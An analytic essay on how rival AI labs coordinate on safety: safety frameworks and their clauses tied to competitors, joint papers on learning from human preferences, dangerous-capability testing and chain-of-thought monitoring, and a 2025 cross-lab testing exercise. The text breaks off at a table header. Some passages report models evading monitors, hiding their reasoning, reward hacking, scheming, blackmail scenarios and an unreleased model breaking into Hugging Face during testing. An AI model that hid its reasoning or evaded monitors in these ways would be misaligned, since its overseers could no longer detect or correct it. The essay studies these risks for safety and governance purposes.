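In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep a dangerous line of research secret, relying on little except personal ties. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried for years about a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting atom split others. That January, in New York, he heard that uranium atoms could split. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing if splitting uranium released neutrons. Szilard promised to send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything.

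No cable came for weeks. Meanwhile Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, told Joliot-Curie about his own uranium work without mentioning secrecy. The French team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The number of neutrons, which would show whether a chain reaction was plausible, was still unpublished. On March 15 German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to delay Columbia's papers. They approached Joliot-Curie through Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who was a close friend of Hans Halban, one of Joliot-Curie's collaborators. Weisskopf cabled Halban a plan under which physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. In the meantime, cooperating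 laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would see the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

Joliot-Curie refused. His team replied in early April that the plan was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's findings. Szilard explained that those findings concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot-Curie published anyway. Weart also attributes the refusal to Joliot-Curie's belief in open science and his team's fear that it would lose funding if it lost credit. He adds that the French doubted everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community were promoting it. Columbia gave up and published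 its own papers. On April 22 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

Weisskopf's friendship with Halban got the proposal a serious hearing, but it couldn't make the French trust laboratories they knew less well. In Granovetter's terms, Joliot-Curie would join only if he was sure nearly everyone else would, and once he refused, Columbia had no reason to hold back from publishing. Professional norms also worked against the plan, because physicists on both sides of the Atlantic had learned that science depends on open publication. The physicists also lacked the shared beliefs about causes that Haas describes. Fermi, Bohr and the French all thought a bomb was unlikely or many years away.

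Szilard understood reciprocity. He argued that if Columbia kept its results private, Joliot-Curie would eventually have to do the same, because Columbia would otherwise be reading French papers without sharing its own. His colleagues gave up on withholding results before anyone could find out whether he was right.

After the cables failed, a committee succeeded in restricting publication. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, came to share Szilard's concern after long conversations with him and another émigré, Eugene Wigner. In the spring of 1940, Breit used a position at the National Research Council to propose that journal editors send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would decide which to hold back, and their authors would later get credit with the original date. In June, two Berkeley physicists published a paper that revealed the first step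 towards making plutonium, and the protests that followed helped settle the argument. Within weeks, the committee controlled the publication of all American fission research. The official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary. It was still nominally in force in June 1945. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) recounts that two papers on the discovery of plutonium reached the *Physical Review* in early 1941 but appeared only in April 1946.

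Personal ties mattered this time too, since they had brought Breit into the effort, but he needed far fewer people to agree. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one editor, who could hold back a paper even if its author had never heard of Szilard. The committee covered only the United States, so it didn't need Joliot-Curie's consent. The war had also changed people's minds. As German troops overran France, Ernest Lawrence, who led physics research at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

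Secrecy may have made a difference to the war. In 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. The American physicists, however, gave up only prompt publication and the credit that came with it. They kept working, and their secrecy helped protect the American lead in building the bomb. Rival AI labs that wanted to slow down together would have to give up much more, and they have no equivalent of the journal editor, because each lab decides for itself when to train and release a model.

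## Did safety frameworks spread between labs through people?

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of a safety norm reaching several competing labs. A safety framework is a lab's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards it will require. No AI company had one at the start of September 2023, but by the following May Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did. People with ties to more than one lab helped start the practice. After that, labs could read one another's policies and governments were asking for them, so it is much harder to show that personal ties influenced later adoption.

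### The first frameworks

The idea for safety frameworks came from METR, an evaluator called ARC Evals until December 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that each developer decide in advance which capabilities it could not yet handle safely, how it would test for them, and what protections each capability would require. If a model reached one of those capabilities before the protections were ready, the developer would pause. Outsiders could check that it had kept these commitments.

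In one example, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). If the developer couldn't prevent misuse, it would not deploy the model, even internally, and if it couldn't prevent theft, it would stop building models with such abilities until its security improved. METR hoped the plan would suit both people who wanted to halt AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, because work would stop only if tests showed danger.

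METR published the proposal on September 26, 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had taken effect a week earlier. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with such a policy. The early texts have a similar structure:

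| Text | Capabilities covered | Safeguards | When the developer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Bioweapons and autonomous replication, as examples | Protection against misuse and theft | Pauses if protections fall behind |
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | Weapons, autonomous replication and, from 2024, AI research | A stricter set at each "AI Safety Level" | Pauses training if safeguards fall behind |
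| OpenAI, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Before release at "High", during development at "Critical" | Halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, from 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research | Security and deployment measures | Withholds broad release until an internal body approves the safety case |

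The labs agree more about which capabilities are dangerous than about where to set the thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one sign of Critical self-improvement is a model that lets OpenAI make progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a doubling of the earlier rate. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not this one of OpenAI's.

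The labs also made different promises about when they would stop. Anthropic's original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required it to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety procedures. OpenAI at first ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Google DeepMind's rule covers approval for release, according to a summary by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. More labs therefore adopted the format of a framework than the promise to pause training.

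### How the idea reached each lab

Some of the people behind the proposal knew both Anthropic and OpenAI well. METR credits Paul Christiano with much of its intellectual content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Christiano had led an alignment team at OpenAI, and by September 2023 was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic. Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

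The evidence that safety frameworks spread through people is strongest for Anthropic. Anthropic published its policy before METR's post came out, so it can't have copied the post, and METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about such policies. The idea almost certainly reached Anthropic through private discussion. Friendship may have made that discussion possible, but this is only an inference, since an evaluator can consult a lab without having friends there.

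The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. One clue is the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", METR's name for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Anthropic's first policy used it as a threshold, and OpenAI's 2025 framework includes it among the risks that need more research. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* records that autonomy was also one of four areas in Google DeepMind's first framework. The phrase is unusual, which suggests that the policies share a source. But METR had used it in public, so a policy writer could have picked it up without knowing anyone there.

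OpenAI's 2025 framework contains direct evidence that it borrowed from other labs' public documents. In October 2024, Anthropic began requiring two documents for its models, one on their capabilities and one on their safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI adopted both and acknowledged in a footnote the parallel with Anthropic's updated policy. In another footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Researchers at these companies may also have talked, but OpenAI could have learned everything it credits from the published documents.

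Anthropic wanted other companies to copy its safety policy. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) offers the policy as an example and lists its own first-year lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late. Anthropic (2026) also claims success, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months. This fits its theory that good practice at one lab leads its rivals to improve. But DeepMind took eight months, and the order of events doesn't show that either lab acted because Anthropic had.

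Governments were pressing for such policies too. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, was already talking about responsible scaling when METR published its proposal. OpenAI's framework came out the month after the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and DeepMind's came out four days before the second, in Seoul. OpenAI (2025) listed its framework as progress on its promises at those summits, and Google DeepMind (2025) linked its own revision to the Seoul commitments. Companies that signed those commitments agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That deadline probably explains why most of the later adopters published frameworks, since a company could meet it without contacts at Anthropic.

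Adoption since then is even weaker evidence that frameworks spread through personal ties, because California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks by law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

Drafts and private messages would be the best evidence for telling these explanations apart. If OpenAI's first draft contained an idea that Anthropic had discussed only internally, somebody must have passed it on. An unpublished practice that arrived with a new hire would also be evidence of personal transmission. Imitation would produce features that appear only after a rival has published them, as with OpenAI's two reports. Government pressure would produce a cluster of policies just before a deadline, including some from companies with few ties to the others. The public record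 fits both imitation and government pressure well. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, personal transmission in 2023 and 2024 is plausible but unproven. DeepMind names the people who drafted its 2025 revision, including Lewis Ho and Celine Smith, so historians could try to interview them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

METR saw from the beginning that a careful lab might slow down while careless ones raced ahead, so its proposal included an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive campaigning for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's early policies also left room to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

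OpenAI added its own version in April 2025. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may lower its requirements in that area. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

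These conditions are stricter than some press coverage suggested, but they could still allow large cuts in safeguards. Suppose three labs have safeguards that score 10, 6 and 2 out of 10, and the third releases a dangerous model. If the first two both had OpenAI's clause, each could cut its safeguards to just above 2 and still be more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but each lab would decide for itself whether it met that condition. METR's clause would have required a lab using it to declare an emergency, whereas OpenAI would only have to announce an adjustment.

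Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing protections.

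Besides competition, Anthropic cited tests that had been less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Some of the strictest requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet. The research organisation RAND had concluded that it was not currently possible to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model.

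Three promises in the new policy depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

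The promise to match careful competitors resembles the stag hunt, in which a lab holds back once it is confident enough that the others will. None of the three covers a close race against a lab with weak safeguards, where the old commitment to pause would have hurt Anthropic most. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Friends at other labs might supply some of that information, but a private assurance would hardly count as strong evidence about every competitor.

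Some critics thought Anthropic's handling of its safety commitments would discourage others from making them. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

### Where the frameworks stand

The current version of Anthropic's safety framework, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It still separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry, and requires regular public reports on the risks from Anthropic's models.

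OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework when it faced the first serious test of the rule on stopping. In August 2026 it found that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Another unreleased model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

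The pause was real restraint by OpenAI, which gave up time and computing power without a matching promise from its rivals. It is less clear how much the framework contributed, because the break-in alone might have forced a pause. Some work on Astra continued under tighter security, and on September 1 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating while preparing the model for release (its first at that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is now rewriting it. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in progress.

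It is also unclear who will maintain OpenAI's framework. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). METR now has a formal role at OpenAI as one of four outside groups that will assess the company's safety work from inside (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

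Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, credits the new version with raising the security standard for models that people could misuse, but calls the governance section thin and criticizes DeepMind for still relying mainly on its own judgement.

### Did weaker rules spread the same way?

Clauses about rivals may have spread along with the frameworks, because METR's original proposal contained one. Karnofsky is the clearest link through a person. He helped METR present the idea in 2023 and then led the work on Anthropic's 2026 revision. His involvement connects the original design to its loosening at one lab, but it doesn't show that anyone carried a weaker rule from one competitor to another.

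Anthropic's revision came ten months after OpenAI's clause, but shared commercial pressure could explain both. An Anthropic executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that one company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor. Executives can see a rival's product launches without hearing about them from a shared contact. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes a review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, as one would expect from competition alone.

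Labs did not always follow when a rival weakened its safety framework. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, arguing that it didn't meet the framework's definition. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a category for models that could manipulate people's beliefs, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports. DeepMind also raised its security standard two months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. DeepMind's staff had many former colleagues at other labs, so these cases suggest that weaker rules did not pass easily between labs through personal ties.

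The three labs now share the view that their safeguards depend partly on everyone else's. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival behaves badly, and Anthropic makes its strongest promises conditional on competitors. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. Each lab can therefore point to the others as a reason to wait. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three are planning a joint standards body, which could give them common requirements that no lab has to adopt alone.

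## What do safety papers written across labs achieve?

Researchers at competing labs also write papers together, which leaves a public record of who agreed on what. Some of these papers report joint research, in which people from different labs run experiments and produce a method. Others jointly endorse a view about what every lab should do. Labs can adopt a useful method without any further agreement, but a shared view has a lasting effect only if they still act on it when that requires sacrifice.

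Four well-known safety papers, from 2016, 2017, 2023 and 2025, have 74 author credits held by 66 people, seven of whom co-wrote more than one of the papers. Paul Christiano co-wrote three, first at Berkeley, then at OpenAI, then at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR grew. These counts suggest that a small group of people appears repeatedly, but famous papers are not a random sample, so the counts don't show how often researchers at rival labs write together.

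### A shared list of problems

In 2016 six researchers tried to turn general worries about AI accidents into problems that their colleagues could work on. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five problems, illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot. A robot in a hurry might knock over a vase (side effects). If it earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, it might cover the mess up (reward hacking). Its owner can't check every decision, so it must learn from occasional feedback (scalable supervision). It shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

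*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* surveyed about 170 papers, by the count in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), and its main contribution was to list problems that were already known. DeepMind had no author on the paper, but its researchers soon built AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated tasks that test several of the same problems. Five years later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper a landmark and went through its five problems in turn. *Revisited* was more critical. It matched three of the list's definitions to real systems and found aspects of the harm that such frameworks don't adequately address.

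Adopting a paper's vocabulary takes a lab almost no effort, so the spread of its terms is weak evidence that joint papers can change what labs do. The collaboration on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may have mattered more for the people in it. Within about a year of the paper, Amodei and Christiano had both joined Schulman at OpenAI, and they were working on one of its five problems with researchers at DeepMind.

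### Learning from human preferences

That problem was scalable supervision. People can recognise a good backflip, but they can't easily write a formula that rewards one, and they don't have time to judge everything an AI system does while it learns. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) offered a solution. Its authors included Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. The method has four steps:

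1. The system tries things, at first more or less at random, and software picks out pairs of short video clips of its behaviour.
2. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that the ones people chose score higher.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the system's policy, the part that chooses actions, to earn high scores from the reward model. The new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats.

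The third step uses the scores to predict human choices. If two clips have total scores of *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ). With scores of 2 and 1, that is about 73%. Training then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, in which case training adjusts the scores more.

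The reward model can score millions of actions after people have judged a few thousand. In the paper's experiments, 5,000 comparisons took people about five hours, which would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Learning from preferences was already established, but the joint team reduced the human work enough to make it practical with deep neural networks.

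The same steps work for text if people compare two written answers instead of two clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites a 2018 paper on Atari games by many of the same people, then work on summarising documents, and then work on following instructions. The work on instructions made chat assistants commercially useful. After its first training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. OpenAI used human comparisons to teach GPT-3 to answer instead. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. It released ChatGPT that November. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls learning from human feedback "key to training early AI assistants".

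Of the four papers, this one most plausibly caused a practice, because the later work cites it, follows its steps and shares some of its authors. But the practice didn't need a norm to sustain it, since any company selling a chatbot wanted the method whatever its rivals did. That demand is also why critics blame the method for speeding up commercial AI. Nobody in 2017 could have known how much the method would be worth. A lab that invented something similar today would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

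### Testing for extreme risks

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, argued that developers should test both whether a model could do serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or by manipulating people (dangerous capability evaluations), and whether it would be inclined to (alignment evaluations). Developers need both because a capable model that behaves well could still do harm if somebody steals or misuses it. The results should affect decisions about training, release and security, and inform policymakers.

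Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. Two of the authors also worked on safety frameworks, Christiano on METR's proposal and Lewis Ho on DeepMind's 2025 revision. DeepMind's practice matches the paper most closely. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity and manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

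Pre-release testing had already begun, however. OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center examine GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, two months before the paper appeared. The paper therefore described a new practice as well as promoting it, and its main contribution was to argue that some decisions should depend on test results.

Writing the paper together also did not commit the researchers' employers to the same tests. Its abstract gives strong manipulation skills as one of two examples of an extreme risk, but OpenAI and DeepMind later made opposite choices about whether to track that kind of risk.

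### A norm of readable reasoning

The 2025 paper is a better test of whether a joint text can sustain a norm, because following this norm can cost a lab money and make its models less capable. The paper concerns the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An automated monitor can read this text and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, the written reasoning was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct the break-in at Hugging Face.

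*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning is informative. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token (a word or part of one). A result from a high layer can get back to a low layer only if the model writes it down. Long chains of reasoning therefore have to pass through the text, which the model uses as working memory. People can usually understand this text because models learn from human writing. On easier tasks the model may not need to write anything down, so harmless-looking text is not proof of safety.

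The paper has 41 authors, including eleven from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from Meta. Its three senior authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Four other people endorsed it, including Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who by then both worked at competitors of OpenAI. The paper contains no new experiments. According to a footnote, the authors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers.

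"Chain of Thought Monitorability" warned that ordinary development choices could make a model's written reasoning unreadable or misleading. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write that instead of showing how it reached its answer. Heavy reinforcement learning could also push the text away from normal language, and new architectures might not need text at all. The paper asked developers to build good measures of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), and weigh them when deciding what to train and release.

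The authors deliberately kept the third request loose. A lab "might" go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to read, or it might accept some loss of readability in exchange for better alignment. The authors worried that firm commitments would rule out safer methods that nobody had tried yet. They also took no position on whether users should see the reasoning, and the labs still differ on this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows outside developers only summaries, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the reasoning itself.

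### Did the paper create the norm?

OpenAI had the norm first. Pachocki writes that when OpenAI launched o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable. The company has tried ever since not to supervise the reasoning in training. Earlier in 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a model's reasoning could catch far more misbehaviour than watching its actions alone. Five of the six OpenAI researchers who co-wrote the joint paper had worked on that study.

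The joint paper may have done more to change opinion elsewhere. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) recall that most people they heard from thought a model's chain of thought was too unreliable to be useful. Their team at Google DeepMind replied that it is misleading mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it. They believe their work, including the joint paper, helped produce "a tentative industry consensus" that readable reasoning is worth preserving. However, they are judging their own influence, and they list several other papers that could have had the same effect.

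Accidents provide more independent evidence that a norm exists, because a lab can only break a rule by accident if it has the rule. Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the grading signal in about 8% of training episodes, at least the second such incident at the company, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI disclosed that it had also accidentally graded the reasoning of several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but called the incidents failures and restated its aim of avoiding them.

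Yet this rule is stricter than anything in the joint paper, which allowed that supervising the reasoning might sometimes be justified. Labs more likely took the rule from OpenAI's practice and from experiments like those of Baker and colleagues. The joint paper did something closer to creating common knowledge, by showing everyone that researchers at the other labs cared about the same thing.

### What the labs have reported

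The first two requests have gone fairly well. In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed scoring whether a person can follow a model's chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a larger set of tests that December, and Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, took up the subject in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

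Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what three labs had published by mid-October 2026:

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read the reasoning? | Reported | Reported | Reported, on a scale of 0 to 4 |
| Does it match how the model reached its answer? | Some tests | Some tests | No systematic reporting |
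| How often do monitors catch harmful behaviour? | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| How much does reading the reasoning help a monitor? | Reported since GPT-5.4 Thinking | Reported for one sabotage test | Reported |
| Recent trend | "Substantial decrease" in monitorability (GPT-6 Astra) | Slightly more control by the model over its reasoning (Claude Mythos 5.1) | "More challenging" to monitor but still legible (Gemini 4 Argon) |

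This is about as much reporting as anyone could have expected from a joint paper with no power of enforcement, although some of it might have happened anyway. The main weakness is that each lab uses its own tests, which outsiders mostly can't repeat. A lab therefore can't tell whether a rival is preserving readable reasoning simply by comparing the two companies' scores.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

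The third request was first seriously tested in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra with "recurrent depth", or looping, which passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes its next token. Looping can make a model much cheaper to run, but it also lets more of the model's reasoning happen where no monitor can read it. If a model has 100 layers and each performs one step of reasoning, it can take 100 steps between tokens. Running half of those layers four times raises that to 250.

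OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote. Astra avoided detection in some tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI had earlier described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. The company also reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, and it extended monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools, which required significant computing power.

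Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before the release that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Pachocki replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring, and he and his colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, publicly answered Pachocki. Kokotajlo and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 paper, and *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute as one between people who had written the warning together. Several critics told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

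OpenAI did much of what the paper had recommended by measuring the decline and publishing it. The paper didn't forbid a release, but it suggested that a developer adopting an architecture without monitorable reasoning should document the decision. OpenAI could argue that this didn't apply because Astra's reasoning was still monitorable enough. But according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed Astra's architecture as of November. If Pachocki's account is right, OpenAI limited the design to keep the reasoning readable and gave up some efficiency as a result, though people outside the company can't check how much.

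Davies and Bearman see a coordination problem here. Most labs seem to value readable reasoning, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that the others will too. The joint paper offered no such assurance, because it showed what researchers valued but not what their employers would give up. Publishing comparable measurements could help, but only if labs act on bad results. OpenAI drew heavy criticism for Astra's results but still released the model.

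Later findings suggest that labs will have to give up more to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining lets models do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. Its researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. If so, avoiding one risky architecture won't be enough, and what began as a norm about good technique might require a lab to slow its general progress to keep the reasoning readable.

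Tomek Korbak, the joint paper's first author, worked on this study. He was at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, when the paper came out, and by November 2025 he was speaking about it as an OpenAI employee. His move put an advocate of the norm inside the lab that would test it hardest, where he helped measure the decline. He has since left OpenAI.

Formal rules are beginning to replace part of what the paper does. Constantin notes that under the European Union's code of practice, AI developers report on monitorability in a filing to the AI Office. Some experts doubt that readable reasoning deserves so much weight. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) objected that "detection is not prevention".

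### Publishing together when labs publish less

The 2017 paper came out of shared experiments, but much of the technical work on readable reasoning has gone on inside single labs. Secrecy makes this kind of joint research harder to repeat. Google DeepMind embargoes some sensitive papers, and Shah and Farquhar write that most of their team's work there on protective measures is unpublished. The team has advised more than 70 outside research projects in two years, so its safety research is not entirely closed. But helping an outside researcher with a public model is easier than showing a competitor how an unreleased one works.

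Architecture is especially awkward to discuss because the details that would show whether a model still needs to write down its reasoning are also commercial secrets. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share such details with outside evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it warns of a high risk of leaks. Sharing them with a rival's researchers would be harder still, even if some were former co-authors.

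## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models?

A lab can let a rival test its models without explaining how they work. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results on August 27. OpenAI called this the first major exercise of its kind. Anthropic found no severely misaligned model, but every model it tested behaved worryingly in at least some simulated situations.

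### How the labs ran the tests

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to VentureBeat, it left out o3-pro because the model didn't work with its testing software. Each lab also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. Both Claude models, as well as o3 and o4-mini, can reason in writing before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly.

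Neither lab examined the internals of the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude through the public API, which lets outside developers send text to a model and receive its answers. Both labs relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe how the models themselves tended to behave, not how safe the finished products were. The labs must have exchanged findings before publishing, since OpenAI's report came out on the same day as Anthropic's and responded to it.

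Anthropic used three methods, described in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman and colleagues, 2025). Automated agents built on Claude generated thousands of long conversations in unusual settings, to see which behaviours came up. Researchers also wrote detailed fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to do something harmful, such as leaking documents or blackmailing somebody. An automated investigator explored each model in 50 sessions of about 100 turns, deciding for itself what to look into.

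OpenAI mostly reused tests it already ran on its own models. The tests covered jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules), hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and scheming, which here meant taking a forbidden action or lying about it afterwards. They also checked whether a model puts its developer's instructions ahead of a user's when the two conflict.

### What they found

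| Behaviour | Tester | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
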